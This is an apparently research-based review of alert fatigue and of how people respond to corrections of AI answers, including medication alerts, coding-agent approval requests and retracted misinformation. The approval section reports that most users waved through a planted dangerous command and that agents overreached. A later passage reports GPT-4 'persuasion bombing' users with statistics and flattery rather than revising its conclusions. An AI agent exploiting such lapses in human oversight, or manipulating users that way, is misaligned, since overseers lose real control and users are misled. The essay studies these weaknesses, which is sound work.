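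The average combines two very different override rates. Doctors overrode 4% of alerts for patients who had never had a prescription for one of these drugs, but 60% for patients who had. All the alerts came from the same system and concerned the same kind of risk, so general weariness with alerts can't easily explain the gap. A doctor may reasonably think that a patient who has taken a drug without trouble can continue. Doctors may also be reluctant to reopen a settled decision. The data can't separate these explanations.

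Many overrides are correct. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that clinicians overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts. The researchers judged 53% of the overrides they reviewed appropriate, but this share ranged from 12% for kidney function alerts to 92% for allergy alerts. The same override rate could therefore be appropriate for one type of alert and dangerous for another.

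People who override an alert may also still act on it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,243 alerts that recommended drugs and tests for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts and postponed another 14.6%. Yet in the randomised trial that produced these data, doctors who received alerts placed orders in line with the recommendations 49.9% of the time, compared with 34.6% for doctors who received none. Some doctors evidently closed the alert and acted on it later.

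The reasons they gave are consistent with this. The most common were plans to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. But the software required a reason, and doctors don't always give a considered one. One of the junior doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed said nobody had explained how to answer such questions, so doctors chose something plausible.

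A developer who counts dismissed corrections would face the same difficulties. For example, an analyst might close a warning and then look up the unemployment rate. A better measure of fatigue is how people respond to warnings known to be valid, and whether that response worsens as they see more warnings. Researchers can measure this by planting an error, as Anthropic did with its coding agent.

### Approval requests from coding agents

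Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask for permission before certain actions, such as deleting files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's own agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. The later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%.

These rates alone don't show that users are careless. If 97% of the requested actions were safe, someone who studied every request would also approve 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they don't accept everything it proposes. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

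Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline is consistent with alarm fatigue, although testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster. Fatigue can't be the main cause of the low overall rate, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless from the start. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most approval requests in its product with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

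People also approve harmful requests when they receive few requests overall. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which overreached. Participants who decided on each action individually approved 40% of the overreaching ones. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because there were so few requests and so many of them deserved rejection. Some participants may not have recognised the overreach, or may not have minded it.

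Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But many of them, like the nurses, try to save their attention for serious cases, as 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

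People who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, which isn't a significant difference. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which may affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many requests they approve.

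These surveys measure what developers say they do. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used records of what reviewers did with code that agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. They compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten submissions. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of each reviewer's reviews.

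Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during those months, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Better code would justify more approvals and give reviewers less to comment on. The median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, though much of that may have been time in a queue.

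Approval requests are only partly comparable to corrections. Both interrupt someone for a judgement about an AI system's work, and most such interruptions may turn out to be needless. But an agent sends an approval request because an action is of a certain type, not because it has found an error, so the share of requests that deserve rejection is probably much lower than the share of a reasonable checker's corrections that are valid. An approval request also halts the work until the user answers, and approving is the quickest way to continue, whereas a user can usually ignore a correction without clicking anything. Finally, a correction gives a reason for doubt, sometimes with a replacement answer, while an approval request may show only a command.

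Approval rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often users act on corrections. They are most relevant to checkers that flag many right answers, because those checkers' corrections come to resemble routine requests. They are much less useful for predicting how users would treat a rare correction that names a specific error.

### What has reduced fatigue

In *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units*, Whalen, Covelle and colleagues (2014) reported that audible alarms on a heart unit fell by 89% after staff changed the monitors' settings. The study compared only one unit before and after the change, and the drop in alarms doesn't show that nurses responded better to those that remained.

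Reducing the number of alerts doesn't necessarily raise the acceptance rate. The hospital system that Massmann and colleagues studied switched off its painkiller alerts in surgical areas in April 2023 to reduce alert fatigue. Doctors accepted 66% of the alerts in 2022, 62% in 2023 and 60% in 2024, and the differences between years weren't significant. But this is weak evidence against switching off alerts, because surgeons had accepted more of them than most doctors, so removing theirs would tend to lower the average.

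Another approach is to vary the form of alerts by severity. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals whose software used the same information about drug interactions. One hospital interrupted clinicians with every alert, while the other interrupted them only for the more serious ones. Clinicians accepted 10% of interruptive alerts at the first hospital and 29% at the second.

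Clinicians accepted 34% of alerts about the most severe interactions without tiers and 100% with them. The tiered system didn't let them continue with those orders, however, so the 100% doesn't show that they paid more attention. The moderately severe alerts, which clinicians accepted 10% of the time without tiers and 29% with them, are better evidence that tiering increases attention. But the researchers compared only two hospitals and didn't assign the systems at random, so other differences between the hospitals may have contributed.

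Coding agents already offer similar options. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang et al., 2026) describes products in which users approve a whole plan instead of each step, or in which administrators choose which actions run freely, trigger a warning or are blocked. Several agents also let users write their own rules for which actions need approval.

Rules that users write in advance can make protection worse. Yan randomly assigned participants either to decide on each action or to write such rules. Among the first 94 valid participants, those with rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach. Only 16 people were in that group, so the size of the effect is uncertain (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points). When their rules sent them an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time. People who saw every action approved 40% of overreaching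 ones, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the rules determined which actions appeared.

More specific alerts can prevent many false alarms, but they miss more errors. The automated check in Claude Code has a fast stage that flags actions liberally and a slower stage that re-examines the flagged ones. Anthropic reports that the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions, but increased misses from 6.6% to 17% in a set of only 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted.

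If 1% of actions were harmful, these rates would raise the positive predictive value from 10% to 68%. Claude Code's check blocks actions instead of warning the user, so the improvement means it blocks fewer actions needlessly. If a checker with the same rates issued corrections instead, users might respond to them about as often as the checker was right, as Bliss and colleagues' students did. They would then act on corrections to about 9% of all errors with the fast stage alone and about 56% with both stages, even though the two stages together would catch fewer errors. Nobody appears to have tested this with users of an AI assistant.

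## Whether the user believes the correction or the first answer

An analyst who notices the warning has two unemployment rates to choose between, 6.4% and 4.6%, and may have no immediate way to tell which is right. Which one the analyst believes may depend on which figure came first, whether other sources agree, and who issued the correction.

Believing more corrections isn't always an improvement, because some are false alarms. For every 1,000 answers, the checker in the earlier example issued 45 valid corrections and 95 false alarms, a positive predictive value of 32%. Suppose each valid correction supplies the right answer, and anyone who accepts a false alarm swaps a right answer for a wrong one. The table shows how many right answers a user has after all 140 corrections.

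| Valid corrections accepted | False alarms accepted | Right answers out of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 95 |
| 40% | 40% | 75 |
| 80% | 80% | 55 |
| 80% | 20% | 112 |

Between the second row and the third, the user's acceptance of valid corrections doubles, but the user ends up with 20 fewer right answers. With this checker, accepting corrections helps only if the user accepts valid ones more than about twice as readily as false alarms (95/45 = 2.1). Experiments therefore need to measure both acceptance of valid corrections and rejection of false alarms, but many report only the first.

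### Anchoring and the weight of advice

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or claim one meets. Researchers who study advice often measure how far people move from a starting estimate:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the analyst starts from 6.4%, sees the correction to 4.6% and settles on 5.8%, the weight is (5.8 − 6.4) / (4.6 − 6.4), or 0.33.

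Averaging two rough forecasts makes sense because their errors may partly cancel out. But when one of two figures for a published statistic is out of date, averaging them makes no sense, so most users would probably choose one or the other. An average weight of 0.33 on the correction among 100 analysts could then mean that 33 switched to 4.6% and 67 kept 6.4%. The weight also doesn't show whether people were right to change their answer, since the best weight is 0 if the correction is a false alarm.

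In most advice studies, participants start with their own estimate. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, cite research in which people gave their own opinions too much weight and heavily discounted advice that differed greatly from them. Someone who asks an assistant for an unemployment rate usually starts with the assistant's answer instead. They may give it up more easily than their own estimate, since they didn't do the reasoning behind it. But they may also hold on to it, because they asked the assistant expecting it to know better than they did. Studies that start with people's own estimates can't show which tendency is stronger.

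### The first source and the second

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI source has more influence when people see it first. They asked 278 US adults to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. After each step, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers had edited the summaries to be clearly positive or negative, so that they sometimes agreed with the reviews and sometimes conflicted.

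According to the researchers' statistical model, an AI summary moved attitudes in its own direction by an average of 0.89 points when people read it before the reviews, but by only 0.39 points when they read it after. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. People who read the AI summary first therefore revised their impression when they read the reviews, while those who read the reviews first were less willing to revise theirs after reading the summary.

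This result may be less discouraging than it looks for AI corrections, which always come second, because the reviews and the summaries differed in more than their authorship. One negative review described a camera shutter that jammed during a photo shoot, while the summaries gave mostly general verdicts. A correction that explains how the first answer went wrong might likewise have more influence than one that only contradicts it. The experiment was also about opinions of products, so it can't show whether people who changed their ratings became more accurate.

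Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones. When the summary came first, the estimated effect was about 1.5 points for negative summaries and 0.3 for positive ones. If bad news generally influences people more, a warning would have an advantage over the answer it concerns. But participants had read only the seller's description before the summary, so their ratings may simply have had more room to fall than to rise.

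Participants also underestimated the AI's influence on them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but in about 28% of cases it had influenced their ratings more than the reviews had. Similarly, an analyst who says they have dismissed the assistant's first figure may still be influenced by it.

Position on a page has a smaller effect. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics, with an AI summary at the top, in the middle, or not included. Compared with no summary, a summary shifted attitudes towards its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Placing it at the top instead of the middle added 0.10 standard deviations for summaries that stressed benefits and 0.17 for those that stressed harms, but only the second difference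 was significant on its own. Placement had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

Participants in this experiment could see the whole page, so they could read the results before the summary wherever the summary appeared. The experiment is better evidence about where to put a correction than about how late it can come.

### When AI sources disagree

Lu and colleagues studied the effect of adding a second opinion to an AI's advice. In their first two experiments, 428 and 516 people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They all saw an AI model's judgement, and most also saw a second opinion on every review. A second opinion that disagrees with the AI works much like a correction.

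Second opinions reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, the rejection of correct AI answers. Measuring only overreliance would have made second opinions look like a success. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly, although people took longer and became more confident in their correct decisions.

Lu and colleagues attribute the problem to second opinions that disagreed with the AI when the AI was right. In a third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could request second opinions. Those who requested at least one relied less on wrong AI judgements than comparable people who never saw second opinions, and they didn't reject more correct ones. This happened only when the second opinions agreed with the AI relatively often. Because participants chose whether to ask, those who did may have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

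The result still supports checks that users start themselves, such as Gemini's former double-check button, at least for errors that raise some doubt. People who ask for a check may have some sense of which answers are doubtful.

More than two AI sources may also disagree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people in Japan advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each of which was right 70% of the time. In the main experiment, 260 participants each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each time, they made an initial prediction, saw the advice and made a final prediction.

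Final predictions were more accurate with three advisers than with one in the income and dating tasks. In the income task, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers weren't significantly better than one in any task.

Tsuchiya and Baba report how often people switched to the advisers' answer when it was right and their own was wrong, and how often they kept their own answer when it was right and the advisers' was wrong. These are the two measures that matter for corrections. With three advisers, the results depended heavily on whether all three agreed. When they didn't, the researchers counted the majority's answer as the advice.

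| Task | Switched to right advice, all three agreed | Switched to right advice, one dissented | Rejected wrong advice, all three agreed | Rejected wrong advice, one dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A dissenting adviser made people better at rejecting wrong advice but worse at accepting correct advice. The researchers interpret the strong response to unanimous panels partly as conformity. But unanimous panels were also right more often than divided ones, so participants had a good reason to follow them.

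In panels of five, a single dissenter also reduced conformity. In the reoffending task, participants who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 67% of the time if all five advisers agreed and 38% of the time if one dissented. With a dissenter, people accepted right advice about half as often (35% instead of 68%) but weren't significantly better at rejecting wrong advice, so the dissent didn't clearly help them. When the panel split three to two, final predictions were no more accurate than initial ones in any task.

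A correction to an assistant's answer usually leaves the user with two conflicting claims and no majority to follow. Participants' confidence fell in most of the tasks when panels divided narrowly, and the analyst could likewise lose confidence and might end up doubting both figures. Participants could return to their own prediction, but an analyst with no prior idea of the unemployment rate has none to return to. The doubt is therefore useful mainly if it prompts the analyst to look up the official figure.

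### Deciding before seeing the advice

People might resist wrong AI answers better if they decided on their own first. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which having people decide first significantly reduced overreliance, compared with showing them the AI's recommendation and explanation at the start. Someone who has already chosen an answer can see when the AI disagrees and has a reason to ask why.

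Their own experiment found no such benefit. The 628 participants chose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional people with different goals and abilities. Some groups saw the AI's recommendation immediately, with an explanation. Another group chose first, then saw an explanation of why the AI's recommendation was better than their choice. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 59% of the time if they had chosen first, and 58% of the time if they had immediately seen either an ordinary explanation or one that compared the AI's recommendation with a likely human choice.

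Several features of the design may explain the difference from earlier studies. People without AI help chose correctly only about 30% of the time, so participants knew little about the task and had little reason to defend their first choice. To make the AI's mistakes plausible, the researchers had it recommend the wrong exercise that non-experts were most likely to choose. Many participants may therefore have made the same mistake before they saw the advice, which would then have confirmed it. The explanation also argued directly against the participant's own choice, which may have weakened any protection that choosing first gave them.

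Deciding first is therefore most likely to help people who know enough to form a sound opinion and who make different mistakes from the AI. It would barely help the analyst, who asked for the unemployment rate because they didn't know it. Participants who chose first also felt less competent than those who saw the advice immediately, so users may dislike a product that makes them guess.

### Automated and human correctors

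Users also judge a correction by its source. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) ran two studies of an automated fact-checker, with 1,372 US participants in all. Participants read a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to its lowest rate in 50 years. The fact-checker then reported that gun ownership hadn't changed.

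In the first study, participants expected such a system to be right about 70% of the time, but their estimates varied widely (SD = 20 percentage points). People who trusted AI more expected higher accuracy, yet they were no less likely to believe the false claim after the correction. Political views made more difference. The more strongly people favoured gun control, the more they continued to believe a claim that supported it.

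In the second study, the researchers told some participants that the fact-checker was 67% accurate and others that it was 97% accurate. Among those told 97%, belief in the false claim was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, and the link between political views and belief was about a third weaker. But people whose views the correction contradicted still resisted it somewhat.

Neither study had a group that saw no correction, so they can't show how much the fact-checker reduced belief. They also tested only a valid correction. The 97% figure would probably have made people more willing to accept a mistaken correction too.

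An advertised accuracy rate is also easy to misread. If a checker correctly judges 97% of right answers and 97% of wrong ones, and 5% of an assistant's answers are wrong, only 63% of the checker's corrections are valid. If the checker is 67% accurate on both, about 10% are valid. A user who takes "97% accurate" to mean that 97% of corrections are valid will accept too many of them.

Many people have firm views on gun control, but most questions to assistants are less divisive. Prior beliefs would probably matter less for an unemployment rate, unless the analyst had a political reason to prefer the higher figure.

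In *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections*, Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025) compared automated and human correctors. They showed US parents a mock Reddit discussion in which someone claimed that the HPV vaccine, which helps prevent cervical cancer, increases the risk of autoimmune disease. Either an account called "AI_checker" or an ordinary user then posted the same correction. A control group saw neither the claim nor a correction.

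On a five-point scale of accurate belief, the averages were 3.53 after the bot's correction, 3.34 after the user's and 3.26 in the control group. Only the bot's correction improved significantly on the control group. The difference between the bot and the user wasn't significant, so the result doesn't show that bots correct better than people. The bot's advantage over the control group also disappeared when the discussion continued with a second false claim, whether or not anyone corrected it.

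Many parents didn't remember who had made the correction. Between 46% and 60%, depending on the group, correctly identified the source of the first correction. A source label can't have much effect on what readers believe if they overlook or forget it.

Other experiments also found that the source's label made little difference when the content was the same. Lu and colleagues got similar results whether they attributed second opinions to people or to another AI model. Tsuchiya and Baba gave a panel of three AI advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone, and found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. People in Wang and colleagues' experiment favoured human reviews over AI summaries when the two conflicted, but the reviews and summaries also differed in content.

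### When the assistant corrects itself

When an assistant corrects itself, it undermines its own authority, since the user learns that it made a mistake. In the closest experiment to this, Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false statement about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, the correction came from Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

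Belief in the false statement fell by similar amounts in all three groups, but with only 40 people in each, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The source had a clearer effect on how people rated Drew on seven-point scales.

| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

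Participants found the chatbot, Drew, more credible when it corrected itself than when another source corrected it, and some took the self-correction as a sign of honesty. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility. But participants rated Drew's trustworthiness only at the end, so the ratings can't show whether it had fallen since the mistake.

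Higher trust isn't necessarily better either, because Drew made the same mistake in every group, and a user who trusts it a little less afterwards may be judging it more accurately. The study also measured trust only with ratings, which were a poor guide to behaviour in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

Participants who felt a stronger social connection with Drew changed their beliefs more when Drew corrected itself, but not when another source corrected it. Sen and Lee recommend building such a connection to make corrections more effective, but they tested only valid corrections. If people accept a correction because they like the chatbot, they may accept its false alarms just as readily. Drew's corrections were also far more thorough than a two-line warning. They were discussions in which Drew asked for the user's reasoning and challenged it with evidence.

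When a user challenges an assistant's answer, the assistant may defend it instead of correcting it. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used OpenAI's GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers analysed 4,339 prompts. When the consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 typically defended it with more statistics. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but didn't change its conclusion.

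Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, objects that the study used a model from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. The second objection matters because a good adviser should defend a sound recommendation against a mistaken challenge. Without a correct answer, nobody can tell how often GPT-4 was wrong to defend its recommendation.

An assistant that backs down when challenged may also be wrong. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) cites research on how language models respond to deceptive language, and a user who talks a model out of a correct answer has in effect produced a false alarm. If the analyst asks "Are you sure?", either a firm defence of 6.4% or an apology is therefore only weak evidence of whether the figure is right.

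The researchers who studied the consultants recommend checking facts outside the chat and having separate AI systems critique a model's output. A separate checker may be wrong, but the user's pressure in the chat can't sway it. Sen and Lee's results suggest that users would rate the assistant more highly if it presented the checker's findings as its own. But that would hide the second source, which users may need to know about when deciding which figure to believe.

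## Why a retracted answer keeps shaping later reasoning

An analyst who believes the warning and changes 6.4% to 4.6% may still keep the next paragraph, which attributes high unemployment to a slump in construction. If a colleague asks whether the government should spend more on job schemes, the analyst might say yes, because so many people are out of work. Psychologists have studied this continued influence of retracted information for more than thirty years, mostly with invented news stories.

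### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert published the best-known experiment in 1994. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated part of it online with the same story. Their 78 participants read 15 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse, one at a time and without being able to go back. Message 6 implied that oil paint and gas cylinders, carelessly stored in a closet, had contributed to the fire. In message 13, some participants read that the closet had held no such materials. Others saw no correction and instead read that the injured firefighters had left hospital. A third group read the correction and then, in message 14, evidence of arson.

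Participants then answered inference questions, such as why the fire spread so quickly. They scored a point for using the retracted claim if they blamed exploding gas cylinders, but not if they blamed bales of paper. Other questions tested their memory of the story and the correction, so the experiment can distinguish people who missed the correction from those who remember it but still use the claim.

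A full version of the experiment needs one comparison group that saw the claim without a correction and another that never saw the claim. The continued influence effect is the gap between people who saw the claim retracted and people who never saw it. The table shows invented scores for six inference questions.

| Group | Average references to the paint or gas cylinders |
|---|---|
| Saw the claim, no correction | 4.5 |
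| Saw the claim, then the correction | 2.3 |
| Never saw the claim | 0.5 |

The claim adds 4.0 references. The correction undoes 2.2 of them (55%), and the remaining 1.8 (45%) are the continued influence effect. Without the third group, a researcher might attribute all 2.3 references to the retracted claim, although people who never saw it would still mention such materials occasionally. The correction might also look like a failure if there were no first group to compare against.

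Many experiments leave out one of these groups. The online replication had no group that never saw the claim. Corrections significantly reduced references to the paint and gas cylinders, but without that group the replication could not measure how much of the claim's influence remained.

The same two researchers later presented the fire as a series of tweets to 365 people, in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022). Participants who saw no correction referred to the paint or gas cylinders 2.9 times as often as those who saw a plain one. But 27% of the people who saw the plain correction remembered it and still referred to the materials at least once.

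A second experiment, with 158 people, added a story about a van crash, in which participants first read that the driver had been drinking. After a plain correction, 22% of those who read this story remembered the correction but still blamed drink at least once, compared with an equivalent figure of 65% for the warehouse fire. These percentages are imprecise because each group had about 20 people. The new version of the fire story also listed flammable substances among the common causes of industrial fires, which may have encouraged people to mention them. Still, the gap suggests that a retracted claim's continued influence depends heavily on the story, so no single percentage from this research can be applied to users of AI assistants.

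### How much corrections usually achieve

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy, which combined the results of many studies and found that corrections had an average effect on belief of *d* = 0.82. Here, *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If beliefs follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person who saw a correction would believe the claim less than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if corrections had no effect.

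Chan and Albarracín combined 75 studies and found that attempts to correct false claims about science did not, on average, succeed (*d* = 0.11, 95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) reply that this null result came from pooling two distinct types of effect into one estimate.

The invented scores above show how pooling can hide a real effect. The corrected group made 2.2 fewer references than the uncorrected group and 1.8 more than the group that never saw the claim. Those two differences average −0.2, which looks like almost no effect, although the correction undid 55% of the claim's influence. The dispute matters because Butler and colleagues estimate that 35% of the papers citing Chan and Albarracín's result treat it as evidence that corrections of science claims do little or nothing.

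Corrections may even backfire. A correction that repeats a false claim makes the claim more familiar, and people tend to find familiar claims more believable. *Vaccination against misinformation* cites a case in which a retraction increased reliance on the claim, but it also cites later work that questions such results.

Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, tested the effect of repeating a claim when correcting it. In their study, 74 students read 12 news stories, including one about a bushfire that someone had supposedly lit on purpose. In some stories, a second article gave a different cause, such as lightning. In others, the second article also began by reminding readers of the original claim and saying that the authorities had ruled it out. The students then rated statements that followed from the original claim, for example that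 the government should spend more on preventing arson. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance on the claim averaged 0.70 without a retraction, 0.55 with only the new cause, and 0.49 with the reminder as well. Reliance was therefore lower when the correction repeated the claim, whereas a backfire effect would have raised it.

Corrections may work even better when the claim is about a person. In *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025), about 300 people in each of three experiments read 27 statements about a man called John. Most were harmless, but one alleged that he had kicked his dog in the head, cut down his neighbours' tree or had an affair with his best friend's wife. Some participants later read a retraction. These experiments had both comparison groups, so they show how much of the damage to John's likeability the retraction undid.

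After the retractions about the affair and the tree, ratings of John didn't differ significantly from those in the group that never read the allegation. After the retraction about the dog, about a fifth of the damage remained. The three experiments together were inconclusive, and Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that the true effect may be very small. An assistant's false statement about someone may therefore be easier to undo than a false explanation of an event, provided the reader sees the retraction.

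### Failures of memory and of updating

Researchers usually explain continued influence in one of two ways. According to the retrieval account, people store both the claim and the retraction, but the claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the retraction takes effort and sometimes fails. According to the model-updating account, people build a mental model of the event as they read and don't fully revise it when the retraction arrives. The analyst might forget the warning while answering the colleague (retrieval), might never have revised the idea of a country with too few jobs (updating), or both.

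Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested the updating account with 435 people. Participants read that a waterworks had shut down because of dead fish in a river. One reporter blamed illegal dumping by a pharmaceutical company, and another later said there was no evidence for this. Each reporter was either a journalist with a record of accuracy or a blogger with a record of errors. Some participants learned about each reporter just before reading what that reporter said, and others learned only afterwards.

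Right after each reporter's statement, the researchers measured the participant's mental model by asking nine questions about what had happened and what would happen next. They measured agreement with the retracted claim after another 45 minutes of other tasks. If continued influence arises only when people search their memories, a reporter's credibility should matter even if participants learn of it late, because they all knew it long before the final test. If it arises while people build the mental model, credibility should matter only if they already know about it at that point.

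The results fitted the updating account. The retracted claim had more influence when the accuser was credible and less when the retractor was credible, but only when participants learned about the reporters beforehand. The model people held after the retraction also predicted their later agreement with the claim (r = 0.57). Part of this correlation may come from overlap between the two sets of questions, although the researchers wrote the earlier set so that people could answer without judging the claim.

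Some of the results don't fit this explanation as well. When participants knew about the reporters beforehand, their original model still predicted their final answers about as strongly as the revised one. Hey and colleagues infer that the retraction created a new version of the model without erasing the old one. The retractor's credibility also affected final answers in a way the revised model didn't explain. Because all participants saw both the claim and the retraction, the experiment can show what strengthens or weakens continued influence, but not how large it is.

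Another test gave more support to the retrieval account. People often find it harder to remember information after moving to a different place. In *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker (2022) reasoned that a move between the claim and its retraction should make the two harder to combine, so people should rely on the claim more. In their first experiment, participants read both parts of a story in one room or changed rooms halfway. Reliance on the claim averaged 4.00 out of 10 in the same room and 3.57 after a change, which was evidence against the predicted increase. In the second, participants played detectives in virtual reality, and the averages were 4.24 and 3.43, respectively.

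The change of place may have made the retraction easier to recall than the claim, which would favour the retrieval account. But the second experiment gave only weak evidence that the change reduced reliance on the claim. The Bayes factor was about 2, so the data were about twice as likely if there was a difference as if there was none. Brain imaging hasn't settled the matter either. Sanderson and colleagues describe one study that found signs of a failure while people were reading the retraction, and a follow-up that pointed to a failure during recall instead.

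Wong and colleagues' eye-tracking data suggest that readers don't simply skip retractions. Readers spent longer on articles with a retraction, even after the researchers adjusted for length, and less time on details unrelated to the cause. Working memory, which people should need to combine a claim with its retraction, didn't predict how much they relied on the claim. The researchers count this as evidence against explanations based on poor integration. However, their two working memory tests had reliabilities of only 0.31 and 0.35, where 1 is perfect, so they could easily have missed a real relationship. More proficient readers did benefit more from retractions.

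### Gaps and disbelief

According to the updating account, people may also resist revising their model because they prefer a complete but wrong explanation to an incomplete one. If the closet held no paint or gas cylinders, the fire has no known cause. Hey and colleagues cite studies in which the retracted claim had more continued influence when it was central to explaining the event, and less when the retraction came with another cause.

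The gaps that retractions leave can't fully explain why retracted claims keep influencing people. In the experiments about John, each allegation explained something else that participants read, such as a visit to the vet with a dog that had a head injury. Retracting that allegation left the injury unexplained, and some of the allegation's influence remained. But retracting the allegation about the tree also left the tree's disappearance unexplained, and in that experiment participants' ratings of John recovered completely.

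The warning replaces the analyst's old figure but doesn't say what should replace the paragraph about construction, which explained why unemployment was high. An assistant's correction may therefore look complete while leaving the user to repair everything that followed from the error.

Another, simpler cause of continued influence could be that people don't believe the retraction. Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, set out to re-examine earlier findings that the effect arises only when people disbelieve the retraction, and that a retractor's trustworthiness matters but expertise doesn't. The standard memory questions can't rule out disbelief, because someone who correctly recalls that the police said there were no gas cylinders may still suspect that the police were wrong.

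Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen have argued that some continued influence from a retracted statement is rational. As Connor Desai and Reimers summarise the reasoning, a retraction that doesn't explain how the error arose gives readers little reason to think it more valid than the original statement, so they may go on giving the original some weight.

A retracted report can reasonably keep some influence if the retraction is weaker evidence than the report was. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that flammable materials caused a fire, or odds of 1 to 4. A report of gas cylinders in the closet quadruples the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. If the retraction is equally strong evidence in the other direction, it divides the odds by four and returns the reader to 20%. If it only halves the odds, the reader ends at 1 to 2, or 33%. That is 13 percentage points higher than the estimate of someone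 who never saw the report, without any failure of memory or updating.

Retractions in these experiments are correct by design, but an AI checker's corrections are often wrong. In the earlier example of a checker with a positive predictive value of 32%, the first answer still has a 68% chance of being right after the warning appears, so a user who keeps using it may be reasoning well. Continued influence is a fault only to the extent that the answer influences the user more than its remaining chance of being true justifies.

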